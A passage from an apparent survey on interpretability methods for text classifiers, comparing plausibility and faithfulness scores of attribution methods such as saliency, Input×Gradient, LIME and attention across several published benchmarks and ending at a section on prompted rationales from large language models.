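The coefficient of 0.80 for BERT on the movie reviews measures only how similarly the two scores order the methods, so it could be high even if all nine methods were poor. The random baseline for the reviews has a MAP of 0.079 and an erasure area of 49.26, where a lower area is better. All nine methods beat the baseline on MAP, and the most human-like, Input×Gradient with the L2 norm, more than doubles its score. On erasure, the same method scores 50.22, slightly worse than random. Only L2 saliency beats random on erasure, by 0.21, and the standard deviation of its area across training runs is about 9. Five methods are worse than random by about 10 to 20 points.

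The explanations of BERT's predictions on reviews agree with people far better than chance, but masking the words they highlight affects the model's output no more than masking random words. This is a dissociation of the second kind, in which a method beats the random baseline on only one score. It occurs in a cell with one of the highest rank correlations in the benchmark, so an evaluator needs to report the baseline along with the coefficient.

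The pattern does not hold for BERT on shorter texts. On e-SNLI, Input×Gradient with the L2 norm has an area of 37.05, compared with 56.05 for random. On the tweets, the areas are 37.04 and 56.45. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that text length is why methods do worse on the reviews overall.

The random baseline is not fully reliable, though, because the table of erasure areas has a single random row for all three models. A random ordering cannot give the same area for models that start from such different levels of accuracy. The problem is clearest for the LSTM, whose F1 on the reviews starts at 0.567. A model that sees only masks has to give every review the same label, which gives an F1 of about 0.33 when the two labels are equally common. If the LSTM's F1 fell in a straight line from 0.567 to 0.33, the area would be 45, which is below the random figure of 49.26. All nine methods beat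 the random figure on the LSTM, with areas from 35.87 to 46.00, but for the weaker ones this may mean only that the LSTM is a poor classifier.

If the random row came from a model other than BERT, the comparison of 50.22 with 49.26 would also need correcting. In the BERT block, Shapley value sampling on e-SNLI has the same mean (56.05) and standard deviation (0.71) as the random row, which may be a copying error. Leaving that method out raises the coefficient for the cell from 0.76 to 0.81, so such an error would not change the overall result.

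### From a gradient vector to a word score

The largest differences in the benchmark come from how a gradient method turns a vector into one number. For BERT on e-SNLI, Input×Gradient with the L2 norm has a MAP of 0.624 and an erasure area of 37.05 (lower is better). With the mean, it has a MAP of 0.356 and an erasure area of 56.98. The L2 version is the best of the nine methods on both tests, and the mean version is the worst on erasure and second worst on plausibility.

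Let $g$ be the gradient for one word and $v$ the vector the method wants to reduce, which is $g$ itself for saliency and the entry-by-entry product of $g$ and the embedding $x$ for Input×Gradient. Each has $d$ entries (768 in BERT). The usual reductions are

$$\text{mean}=\frac1d\sum_{k} v_k,\qquad \text{mean absolute value}=\frac1d\sum_{k}|v_k|,\qquad L_2=\sqrt{\sum_{k} v_k^2}$$

Suppose one word has entries 0.6 and −0.5 and another has 0.1 and 0.1. The second word ranks higher by the mean (0.10 against 0.05), but the first ranks higher by the mean absolute value (0.55 against 0.10) and by the L2 norm (0.78 against 0.14).

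The cancelling of positive and negative entries under the mean explains why saliency scores almost the same with the mean as with the L2 norm (0.614 and 0.615 for BERT on e-SNLI), while the other two gradient methods score much worse with the mean. Zaman and Belinkov define saliency with the absolute value of each gradient entry, taken before averaging, but keep the signs in Input×Gradient. If Atanasova and colleagues did the same, nothing could cancel in saliency. The guided backpropagation scores support this reading. With the L2 norm, guided backpropagation has the same MAP and the same area as saliency for BERT on e-SNLI, so its gradients there must be nearly identical to the plain ones. With the mean, its MAP drops to 0.340, and the gap from saliency's 0.614 seems to depend on whether the program removes the signs before averaging.

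The mean version of Input×Gradient is also arguably the standard one. Both *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describe "gradient times input" as the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, $\sum_k g_k x_k$. This is $d$ times the mean in the formula above, and $d$ is the same for every word, so both versions rank the words identically. A developer who read that Input×Gradient did best for BERT on e-SNLI and then ran the dot-product version would be using the method that scored a MAP of 0.356, not far above the random baseline of 0.297.

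Plain gradients come in more versions than a typical comparison includes. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* lists six, from three reductions (the L1 norm, which ranks words like the mean absolute value, the L2 norm and the mean), each computed from either the probability of a class or its raw score. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) uses the L2 norm because earlier work found it the most faithful option for finding shortcut words in a BERT model. That test does not rely on human rationales, and its result agrees with the erasure results here.

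### Nine methods, but fewer independent results

A rank correlation over nine items is imprecise even when the items are unrelated. On the reviews, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.96 for BERT's correlation of 0.80, and of −0.60 to 0.74 for the CNN's 0.13. The intervals overlap widely, so the benchmark does not show a real difference in correlation between the two models.

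People who evaluate automatic summaries have the same difficulty, because they too correlate two scores over a small set of systems. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) recommends reporting an interval with each correlation coefficient, since the coefficient is only a point estimate. These intervals can be very wide. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.84 for the correlation on one dataset between human judgement and ROUGE-2, a widely used score based on shared word pairs.

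An evaluator who has the scores for each text can estimate such an interval by drawing texts at random with replacement, recomputing both scores and the coefficient, and repeating this many times. The interval reflects how much the coefficient depends on the choice of texts, but not how much it depends on the choice of attribution methods. Estimating that would require resampling the methods as well, and nine are too few for that to work well.

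*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* also found that scoring the automatic metrics on the whole test set, not just the part people had judged, narrowed the intervals. The equivalent here would be to measure erasure on every text, with or without a human rationale. This is worth doing only if the annotated texts are a random sample of all the texts, because otherwise the two tests would use different kinds of example.

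Three of the nine methods, mean saliency, L2 saliency and L2 guided backpropagation, have nearly the same scores throughout, so they are effectively one result. When only L2 saliency is kept from these three, seven methods remain and the coefficient falls in six of the nine cells. The largest drop is for the CNN on tweets, from 0.63 to 0.32. The coefficient rises in the other three cells, to 0.86 for BERT on reviews, 0.93 for BERT on tweets and 0.29 for the CNN on reviews.

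Adding Input×Gradient with the L2 norm to the trio gives a group of four methods whose scores are never negative (assuming that saliency does use absolute values). These four have the four smallest erasure areas in all nine cells, and the four highest MAP scores in six of them. This split alone can produce most of the correlation. Suppose four methods take the first four places on both tests, and the order within the four, and within the remaining five, is random. The average rank is then 2.5 in one group and 7 in the other, against 5 overall, and the expected coefficient is

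$$\frac{4\times 2.5^2 + 5\times 2^2}{60}=\frac{45}{60}=0.75$$

where 60 is the sum of squared deviations of the ranks 1 to 9 from their mean. The observed values of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76 are what one would expect from the split alone. To see whether there is any agreement beyond it, the evaluator can compute the coefficient for the five methods outside the group, which are Shapley value sampling, LIME, occlusion and the mean versions of Input×Gradient and guided backpropagation:

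| Model | e-SNLI | Movie reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| CNN | −0.60 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| LSTM | −0.40 | −0.21 | −0.40 |

Six of the nine coefficients are negative. With only five methods, each coefficient is very unreliable (random orderings reach 0.9 or −0.9 about one time in twelve), so the table is not evidence that plausible methods in this group are less faithful. But it does show that a high coefficient over all nine methods is little help in choosing between, for example, LIME and occlusion. The benchmark supports one broad finding, that gradient methods which discard the sign do better than the others on erasure and usually on human agreement. It provides little evidence on whether plausibility is a good guide to faithfulness among the rest.

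Spearman's coefficient also treats every step in rank as equal. For BERT on the reviews, the methods in first and fourth place on erasure are 1.17 points apart, while the gap between fourth and fifth is 8.82 points. Disagreement over which of the top four methods comes first accounts for 18 of the 24 in the worked example's sum of squared rank differences, although retraining the model could easily change their order. Plotting the two scores against each other first, with the random baseline marked on both axes, shows such clusters.

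### A formula that points the other way

Atanasova and colleagues give a formula for the erasure area that measures the fall in performance, so a larger area would be better, but in the caption to their results they write that lower scores are better. Following the formula would reverse the ranking and flip the sign of every coefficient in the benchmark, so 0.80 would become −0.80.

The reported areas must be areas under the curve of performance itself, as the caption says. On the reviews, the LSTM starts at an F1 of 0.567 and can hardly fall below 0.33, so the area under a curve of the drop in F1 could be at most about 23, whereas the reported areas run from 35.87 to 46.00. The paper's text is consistent with this, since it describes Input×Gradient with the L2 norm as particularly faithful on e-SNLI, where its areas are the smallest. The check is still useful because Dhaini and colleagues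 included the same measure in their 2025 package.

### One average for five properties

Atanasova and colleagues also give each method a single score, which is the mean of five measures after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1. The measures are agreement with humans, faithfulness, how well the attribution scores predict the model's confidence, whether copies of the model that process a text similarly get similar explanations, and whether similar texts get similar explanations.

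For BERT on e-SNLI, LIME has the highest mean score across the five properties, 0.809, compared with 0.796 for Input×Gradient with the L2 norm. But LIME ranks only seventh of nine on MAP and fifth on erasure, while Input×Gradient ranks first on both. LIME has the higher mean because it does better overall on the other three properties. On the movie reviews, the random baseline has a mean of 0.517, higher than four of the nine methods.

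A single average may help someone who values all five properties equally, but it can't show whether plausibility and faithfulness agree. A method that is strong on one and weak on the other can get the same average as one that is mediocre on both. The paper's conclusion that gradient methods are best overall rests partly on this average and partly on the separate scores, and only the separate scores are relevant to how the two tests relate.

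### Correlation across methods, models and examples

In their discussion of faithfulness, Atanasova and colleagues write that "models with high Faithfulness scores do not necessarily have high Human agreement scores". This sentence follows a remark that the CNN gets the highest faithfulness scores for most methods. It compares models rather than attribution methods, so it does not contradict the mostly high coefficients above.

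For Input×Gradient with the L2 norm on e-SNLI, BERT has a MAP of 0.624 and an area of 37.05. The CNN has a lower MAP, 0.580, but a better (lower) area, 31.55. BERT's explanations are therefore closer to the human ones, while the CNN's do better on erasure. Across the nine methods, BERT has the highest MAP for seven and the CNN has the smallest area for six. These differences between models are compatible with a coefficient of 0.76 among the methods for BERT, because that coefficient is calculated from BERT's scores alone.

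There are three separate correlations that a study might report, and they can have different signs on the same data.

Correlating the two scores across attribution methods, with the model and dataset fixed, shows a developer whether the more plausible method is also the more faithful one.

A correlation across models, with the method and dataset fixed, shows whether the method gives more faithful explanations for models whose explanations look more human. With the three models in the benchmark, ρ can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1 when there are no ties. For Input×Gradient with the L2 norm on the reviews, ρ is −1 because BERT has the highest MAP and the worst area (50.22), the LSTM has the lowest MAP and the best area (36.03), and the CNN is between them on both.

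Comparing erasure scores across models is risky, however, even with a perfect attribution method. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models of four inputs, each either 0 or 1. The first model has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When all four inputs are 1, both models output 1, and the correct attribution of each input is its weight. Removing the inputs one by one, most important first, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model the total drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model has the better comprehensiveness score only because it relies mainly on one input.

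Real models differ in the same way. On short restaurant and business reviews, Edin and colleagues searched every possible order of the words for the best comprehensiveness that any method could achieve. The limit averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Their remedy is to rescale the score between its lowest and highest possible values for that model and text:

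$$\text{normalized score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{lowest}}{\text{highest}-\text{lowest}}$$

For long texts they approximate the limits with a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step.

Edin and colleagues then compared the rankings before and after rescaling on five datasets, using Kendall's coefficient. Like Spearman's, it runs from −1 to 1, and it depends on how many pairs are in the same order. The coefficients were between 0.81 and 0.99 for rankings of attribution methods within one model, but as low as 0.25 for rankings of models. Rescaling therefore leaves a correlation across methods mostly intact but can substantially change a correlation across models. They found eleven published studies that compared models on the unscaled scores. They caution that their tests covered too few models and tasks to rule out a need for rescaling within a single model.

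Correcting the movie-review figures shows the same sensitivity. Each area can be expressed as a share of the distance between the model's starting F1 and the 0.33 it would get on fully masked reviews. Input×Gradient with the L2 norm then scores 0.12 for the LSTM, 0.32 for BERT and 0.36 for the CNN (lower is still better). BERT and the CNN swap places, and the correlation with MAP across the three models changes from −1 to −0.5. This correction is much cruder than rescaling each text, because it ignores how many words each model relies on.

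A correlation across examples compares individual texts while keeping the model and the method fixed. It would help someone who uses a product and sees one heat-map for one decision to judge whether a convincing heat-map is more likely to be faithful than an odd-looking one. The benchmark cannot answer this because its erasure score is the area under a curve of F1, which exists only for a whole set of texts, and the published tables contain averages. An evaluator would need a score for each text, such as comprehensiveness, and the average precision for the same text.

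Text length alone can make the two scores correlate. Short texts have a higher average precision by chance, and if their predictions are also easier to disturb by removing a few words, the scores will rise and fall together regardless of the quality of the heat-map. Subtracting each text's random baseline from both scores removes some of this effect.

Another solution comes from the summarization literature, where researchers correlate scores either across all summaries pooled together or within groups that share a source document. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* groups them. Applied to heat-maps, grouping means ranking the attribution methods on each text separately, computing a coefficient for that text and averaging the coefficients, so long and short texts are never compared with each other. The average is again a correlation across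 methods, but measured one prediction at a time, so it shows how often the more plausible of several heat-maps for the same decision is also the more faithful one.

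## Results from other studies of trained classifiers

In the 2020 benchmark by Atanasova and colleagues, the rank correlations between plausibility and faithfulness were mostly high, so the more plausible method was usually the more faithful one too. Results from other studies of text classifiers are less consistent. Most of these studies rank attribution methods on a fixed model, as the benchmark does, but a few rank models. They also measure faithfulness in different ways, which greatly affects how far the two scores agree.

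### Thirteen variants on sentence pairs

Zaman and Belinkov came closest to repeating the benchmark. They scored eight methods on natural language inference, or 13 variants counting mean and L2 versions separately. They correctly conclude that the best methods for plausibility and for faithfulness are different, but the difference in plausibility is tiny. Saliency and the L2 version of guided backpropagation have the highest MAP, 0.653, while Input×Gradient with the L2 norm, which they recommend as the most faithful, has 0.651.

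They base that recommendation on their own test, which deletes nothing from the text. They give a multilingual model an English sentence pair and its translation, and compute attributions for both. An alignment program then matches the words, and each English word gets the summed scores of its counterparts, so "8pm" gets the sum of the scores for the German words "20" and "Uhr". The faithfulness score is the Spearman correlation between the English scores and the aligned ones, averaged over the texts and over Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. They reason that a translation is a similar input, so a faithful method should explain it similarly, and the model never has to read a text with words missing.

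This test measures consistency, so a routine that highlighted every noun in every language would score well without using a model. The score also depends on how well the model handles the language. The average across all methods was 0.41 for Spanish and 0.14 for Thai, where the model was also less accurate.

Zaman and Belinkov's published scores are enough to compute the rank correlation between MAP and each of their three faithfulness scores. They computed attributions for two outputs, the score of the model's top prediction and its loss on the gold label, so there are six coefficients:

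| Faithfulness score | Explaining the top prediction | Explaining the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Sufficiency | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Agreement across translations | 0.57 | 0.61 |

All six coefficients are positive, but the two for comprehensiveness deserve little weight. The 13 variants score between 0.278 and 0.316 on comprehensiveness, so a change in the third decimal place can move a method several ranks. Zaman and Belinkov make a similar criticism of the erasure scores, whose standard deviation across methods is 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. The standard deviation for agreement across translations is 0.25, so that measure separates the methods much better. It also gives nearly the same coefficient for both outputs.

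Much of the remaining disagreement comes from layer activation, which scores each word by the values one layer of the network produces for it. The scores don't depend on the label, so they are identical for both outputs. The mean version has the lowest MAP, 0.230, but the second-best sufficiency. The L2 version ranks second on agreement across translations and last on sufficiency. Without these two variants, the three coefficients for the top prediction are between 0.74 and 0.79. However, three of the remaining 11 variants are near-copies of saliency, which inflates the figures. The plausibility and faithfulness scores also come from different models and data.

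Zaman and Belinkov also released e-XNLI, a set of highlights in 15 languages. They computed saliency scores on the English texts, kept the words above a threshold and projected the result onto the translations, so the highlights are not human rationales. When they measured the plausibility of saliency on this dataset, it got a MAP of exactly 1.0 in English because they were comparing the method with its own output. Annotators corrected a sample of 30 texts in each of four languages, and the F1 between the automatic and corrected highlights ranged from 0.68 in Arabic to 0.85 in Russian. The annotators started from the automatic highlights, which probably made them agree more than if they had started from unmarked text.

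### Attention against LIME on hateful posts

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, scored attention and LIME for plausibility and faithfulness, using the same classifiers and the same social media posts for both tests. The classifiers were BERT and a recurrent network that reads each post word by word in both directions and has an attention layer on top. The researchers trained each classifier twice, once on the labels alone and once with an added penalty whenever its attention departed from the words that annotators had highlighted. For the scores that need a cut-off, they kept the top five tokens, since annotators highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post.

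| Classifier | Method | Token F1 | Precision-recall area | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, labels only | Attention | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent, labels only | LIME | 0.386 | 0.650 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| Recurrent, with highlights | Attention | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| Recurrent, with highlights | LIME | 0.407 | 0.685 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
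| BERT, labels only | Attention | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, labels only | LIME | 0.468 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT, with highlights | Attention | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, with highlights | LIME | 0.452 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

For the recurrent network trained on labels alone, LIME is slightly ahead on every score in the table. After training on the highlights, attention is far more plausible than LIME but less faithful on both erasure scores. For ordinary BERT, attention leads on plausibility and narrowly on comprehensiveness, while LIME leads on sufficiency. For BERT trained on the highlights, LIME leads on all four scores.

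Mathew and colleagues also report overlap F1, which rewards unbroken phrases. Attention scores higher than LIME on it for all four classifiers, though by as little as 0.005. LIME has better sufficiency for all four and better comprehensiveness for three. If overlap F1 were the only plausibility measure, plausibility and faithfulness would therefore seem to rank the two methods consistently in opposite orders.

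Training on highlights raised the precision-recall area of the recurrent network's attention from 0.643 to 0.841, but its comprehensiveness rose only from 0.278 to 0.281 and its sufficiency got worse. The network learned to put its attention where annotators would, but its predictions did not depend on those words any more than before. Mathew and colleagues also found that increasing the weight of the penalty improved plausibility and sufficiency but lowered comprehensiveness.

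The table has no random baseline, so it doesn't show whether a comprehensiveness of 0.28 is good. The labels are also contentious, with a Krippendorff's alpha between annotators of only 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a classifier that disagreed with 597 of the 1,922 labels in its test sample. Two researchers reviewed those posts and judged 335 of the cases problematic, for example because a post labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group. They reviewed only posts where the classifier disagreed with the label, so the figure is not an error rate for the dataset. But if 335 of 1,922 labels are doubtful, the highlights people gave to justify them are doubtful too, and differences of 0.02 in token F1 mean little.

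### Training a model to highlight like a person

The effect of training on highlights also appears in the automatic grading of short exam answers. Sato, Funayama and colleagues (2022), in *根拠箇所に基づく自動採点結果の説明* (roughly, "Explaining automatic scoring results by their evidence passages"), used Japanese mock-exam answers in which graders had marked the passage that earned each score. They trained a separate recurrent network with attention for each of 33 scoring criteria, each on only 200 answers, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

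They compared attention, saliency, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and a random baseline. They measured plausibility as F1 against the graders' passages, and faithfulness by comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a deletion rate. The deletion rate is the share of words one has to mask, starting with those with the highest attribution scores, before the predicted score changes (lower is better). They left out answers with a predicted score of zero, because masking words should not change that score.

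The models came in four versions. The simplest learned only to predict scores. The other three also learned to make their attention weights, their Integrated Gradients scores, or both match the graders' passages.

| What the model learned to match to the passages | F1, attention | F1, Integrated Gradients | Deletion rate, attention | Deletion rate, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.477 | 0.462 | 0.226 | 0.196 |
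| Attention | 0.793 | 0.558 | 0.230 | 0.170 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.549 | 0.753 | 0.158 | 0.144 |
| Both | 0.788 | 0.753 | 0.163 | 0.140 |

Integrated Gradients has the lower deletion rate in every row, but which method is more plausible depends on which one's scores training had pushed towards the passages. In the second row, attention's F1 is 0.235 higher than that of Integrated Gradients, though attention is still less faithful. Attention's F1 is also 0.316 higher than in the first row, but its deletion rate did not improve, much like that of attention in the recurrent network that Mathew and colleagues trained on highlights.

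Over the four methods other than the random baseline, the rank correlation between F1 and the deletion rate (with better scores ranked first in both) is −0.21, −0.63, 0.40 and 0.80 for the four rows. Correlations over four methods are crude, and the first is close to meaningless because the F1 scores in that version lie within 0.015 of one another. Even so, on the same data, the two measures ranked the same methods in roughly opposite or similar orders depending on how the model was trained. All four methods did far better than random on every test (the random F1 is about 0.36 and the random deletion rate is between 0.53 and 0.60), so none was plausible but no more faithful than random.

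Sato and colleagues also looked at individual answers. In one, the attention weights fell largely on the passage the grader had marked, but the predicted score changed only after masking 47% of the words. With Integrated Gradients, it changed after masking 12%. Integrated Gradients tended to highlight words around the marked passage, so they suspect the model was grading from those words, which happened to correlate with good answers. If so, the Integrated Gradients heat-map was more useful despite being less plausible, because it exposed this fault in the model.

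They advise choosing between attention and Integrated Gradients according to whether plausibility or faithfulness matters more. Training on the passages also raised agreement with the human graders' scores, from 0.739 to 0.782 when the model learned from both signals.

### Short rules that people like

El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, report the clearest inversion. They explained eight sentiment classifiers with LIME, SHAP and anchors. An anchor is a rule made of a few words that keep the prediction the same even when the rest of the sentence is replaced with other words. Anchors are not strictly attributions, since they include or exclude words without scoring them.

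Ten data scientists marked the words that supported the sentiment of 1,973 sentences from film reviews. El Zini and colleagues found that anchors matched these annotations best on all eight classifiers, whether they counted every word that anyone had marked or only the words that the annotators agreed on. The annotators differed a lot, which makes this result stronger. Sentences averaged 3.1 words marked by anyone and 0.9 agreed words, and 934 sentences had no agreed word.

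The faithfulness score was the classifier's accuracy when given only the words in the explanation. BERT's accuracy was 92.6% on LIME's words, 87.6% on SHAP's and 67.3% on those from Anchors. LIME scored highest for all eight classifiers, although its lead over SHAP on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, was under 0.1 percentage points at the lowest threshold. Anchors scored lowest for six classifiers and beat SHAP on the other two.

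The faithfulness test is questionable, however, because accuracy measures agreement with the correct label, not with the model's own prediction. Seven of the eight classifiers were more accurate on LIME's words alone than on full texts, with the simplest network rising from 71.4% to 88.4%. The full-text figures come from a different set of reviews, so some of the gain may be due to that difference. If the gain is real, using only LIME's words corrected many of the classifier's errors, which a faithful explanation of those errors would not be expected to do. El Zini and colleagues interpret the gain as a sign that LIME picks out words with concentrated sentiment, which is probably closer to what the test measures.

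The anchors' low score is also hard to interpret. The search for an anchor replaces the words outside it with random ones of the same part of speech, so the classifier always sees a full-length sentence. The accuracy test deletes those words and leaves a fragment. El Zini and colleagues note that fragments may mislead a model trained on whole sentences, and that explanations sometimes lose a negation. An anchor can therefore hold up when the other words are replaced but fail when they are deleted. The methods also did not all keep the same number of words. LIME and SHAP kept every word above a threshold, while the length of an anchor depends on the rule, so a method may have scored badly just because it kept very few words.

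### The case for agreement

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, found no trade-off between the two qualities, contrary to the common belief that improving one worsens the other. They compared six methods on BERT and RoBERTa, using the models to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2), the intent behind requests such as "find an album called just call me stupid" (SNIPS) and the topic of newsgroup posts (20Newsgroups). Shapley values and LIME generally did best on faithfulness, and they also shared the most top words with the reference ranking.

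The gaps on 20Newsgroups are very large:

| Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness, BERT | Sufficiency, BERT | Comprehensiveness, RoBERTa | Sufficiency, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.887 | −0.057 | 0.839 | −0.087 |
| LIME | 0.688 | 0.136 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4 | 0.585 | 0.307 | 0.575 | 0.337 |
| Raw attention | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.202 | 0.628 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.268 | 0.560 | 0.232 | 0.516 |
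| Integrated Gradients | 0.216 | 0.613 | 0.224 | 0.522 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.682 | 0.122 | 0.645 |

The GPT-4 row is the most interesting evidence for agreement in these studies. GPT-4 saw the text and the predicted topic but had no access to the classifier, so it had to guess which words ought to matter. Masking those words lowered BERT's probability for its prediction by 0.585, more than masking the words chosen by the gradient and attention methods, which use the model's internals. A sensible reader seems able to guess well which words classifiers like these rely on. For these classifiers, the result supports the argument that an accurate model must use the evidence people would mark.

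GPT-4 also stands in for the human annotators, which limits how far the result extends because the plausibility score measures agreement with another language model. Lu and Ma checked it against one NLP researcher, on about 80 texts for each model and dataset, and the rank correlations were 0.71 and 0.77 on SST-2 and 0.86 and 0.83 on SNIPS. These correlations are respectable, but they depend on one person's judgments, and Lu and Ma report no such check for 20Newsgroups, the dataset that produced the faithfulness gaps in the table.

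Lu and Ma's texts are short and unusual. They kept only texts in which the model's tokenizer splits no words. For BERT, this left 89 of the 7,019 test posts from 20Newsgroups, with an average of 24 words. The SST-2 and SNIPS texts average between 7 and 9 words. Lu and Ma report that on both of these datasets, the top four words from Shapley values and from LIME overlap with GPT-4's top four by more than 60%. But four words picked at random from a text of $n$ words would overlap by $4/n$ on average, which is about 54% for BERT's texts in both datasets and 45% for RoBERTa's longer SST-2 texts. So 60% may be only six points better than chance. A high overlap would mean much more on 20Newsgroups, where the chance level is about 15%. Lu and Ma say that the same two methods score higher on that dataset as well.

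Each method's full ranking of the words correlated only weakly with GPT-4's on SST-2 and SNIPS. Lu and Ma treat this as less important than the overlap among the top-ranked words, with some justification. For the phrase "something the true film buff will enjoy", GPT-4 put "enjoy" first and ended with "buff", "will" and "the", and the order of those last three is arbitrary. But MAP and the precision-recall area depend on the ranking down to the last marked word, so the weak correlations suggest that a different plausibility score might not have put Shapley values and LIME ahead by much.

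The gradient methods' poor results are also hard to reconcile with the earlier benchmark, in which gradient methods with the L2 norm did best. Lu and Ma do not say how they reduced each gradient vector to one number, and taking the mean would have put these methods at a disadvantage. Shapley values and LIME compute their scores by altering the input, as the erasure test does. The study shows that a method can lead on both tests at once, but not that the other methods would rank in the same order on both, or that the same methods would lead on long texts with real human rationales.

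### Rankings of models, and medical records

*DuTrust* (2021) introduces a sentiment dataset for evaluating how trustworthy models are and compares models on it. It measures faithfulness by how similar a method's explanations are for a text and a slightly altered copy, which is closer to Zaman and Belinkov's translation test than to erasure. An LSTM had the most faithful explanations under every attribution method. Under LIME, plausibility rose with the model's accuracy but remained well below it. LSTMs are usually less accurate than pre-trained transformers, so the models probably rank differently on faithfulness than on plausibility, as they do for some methods in the 2020 benchmark.

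The results of El Zini and colleagues suggest caution about any ranking of models. On their faithfulness test, the only recurrent network among the eight classifiers scored higher than BERT with LIME explanations (93.9% against 92.6%) but much lower with SHAP explanations (76.8% against 87.6%).

In medicine, the corresponding task is ICD coding, which assigns standard diagnosis codes to patients' records. Annotated evidence is expensive because it takes specialists, so it matters whether a model needs it. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) compares models' highlights with annotated evidence and finds that a model trained on the evidence produces more exact matches and fewer complete misses. A model trained without it, using a penalty on large input gradients, did about as well overall. However, that method, which comes from a separate 2024 study by Edin and colleagues, still used the annotated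 evidence to set the score above which a word counts as highlighted, so part of its agreement with the specialists came from their own annotations. Any study that tunes a cut-off on human rationales and then scores plausibility against such rationales has the same problem, which carries over to any erasure test that uses a cut-off chosen that way.

Among studies from 2025, the film-review demonstration by Dhaini and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing methods on both plausibility and faithfulness. Different methods led on the two tests. Integrated Gradients led on neither, but it had the simplest explanations, with its scores concentrated on the fewest words.

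### Images

For image classifiers, plausibility can be measured against boxes drawn around objects instead of human rationales. A localization score measures how much of an attribution falls inside the box for the predicted object. The box records where a person sees the object, so if a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful attribution would score low. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) shows that localization can change readily with the design of the method while the network stays fixed. The paper derives gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation from a game in which two players trace paths back from the output, then varies the players' behaviour, for example by making them avoid unstable neurons. One variant located objects better than every competing method on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Changing how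 the method passes through the attention layers raised its localization score from 0.624 to 0.711. The paper also applies the standard check of randomizing the network's weights step by step, and finds that heat-maps stay similar although the computation behind them has changed. A heat-map can therefore fall on the object without depending much on what the network learned, so a gain in localization needs a separate faithfulness test before it counts as a better explanation.

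### The classifier studies side by side

The table covers the text-classifier comparisons that pair a plausibility result with a faithfulness result. Where there are enough methods to compute a rank correlation, "matching" means a coefficient above 0.5, "inverted" means one below −0.5, and "weak" means anything in between. In smaller comparisons, "matching" means the same method scores best on both tests, "inverted" means the most plausible method is among the least faithful, and "weak" means the result is split or different methods score best without a clear reversal.

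| Study | What it ranked | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | Nine methods, separately for three models | e-SNLI, film reviews, tweets | Matching in eight of nine cases, weak for the CNN on film reviews |
| Zaman and Belinkov | 13 variants, averaged over models | e-SNLI for plausibility, XNLI for faithfulness | Matching on translations; matching or weak on comprehensiveness, depending on the explained output; weak on sufficiency |
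| Mathew and colleagues | Attention and LIME, separately for four classifiers | HateXplain | Matching for two, weak for BERT trained on labels, inverted for the recurrent network trained on highlights |
| Sato and colleagues | Four methods, separately for four kinds of training | Japanese exam answers | Inverted after training attention on passages, matching after training both signals, weak otherwise |
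| El Zini and colleagues | LIME, SHAP and anchors, separately for eight models | Film-review sentences | Inverted for six models, weak for two |
| Lu and Ma | Six methods, separately for two models | SST-2, SNIPS, 20Newsgroups | Matching at the top, with GPT-4 in place of people |
| Attanasio and colleagues | Six methods on one model | Ten HateXplain posts | Weak |
| Dhaini and colleagues | Eight methods on one model | Film reviews | Weak |
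| *DuTrust* | Models, with the method fixed | Sentiment texts | Weak |

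## Results from large language models

The text classifiers in the earlier studies each learned one task and give a probability for each label. A large language model can often do the same task without that training. The user writes a prompt containing the text and the allowed labels, and the model responds with one of the labels. Attribution methods still work because they can explain the score of the label word that the model generates. Another explanation is much easier to get: the user can ask the model which words decided its answer. The words it names are called a prompted rationale.

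When a large language model is prompted for a rationale, it names the important words in a separate step, and these need not be the words that produced the label. Because the model learned from text that people wrote, its choices will probably look sensible whether or not they are faithful. Prompted rationales are therefore a good place to look for explanations that score well on plausibility and badly on faithfulness.

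### Prompted rationales and attribution methods

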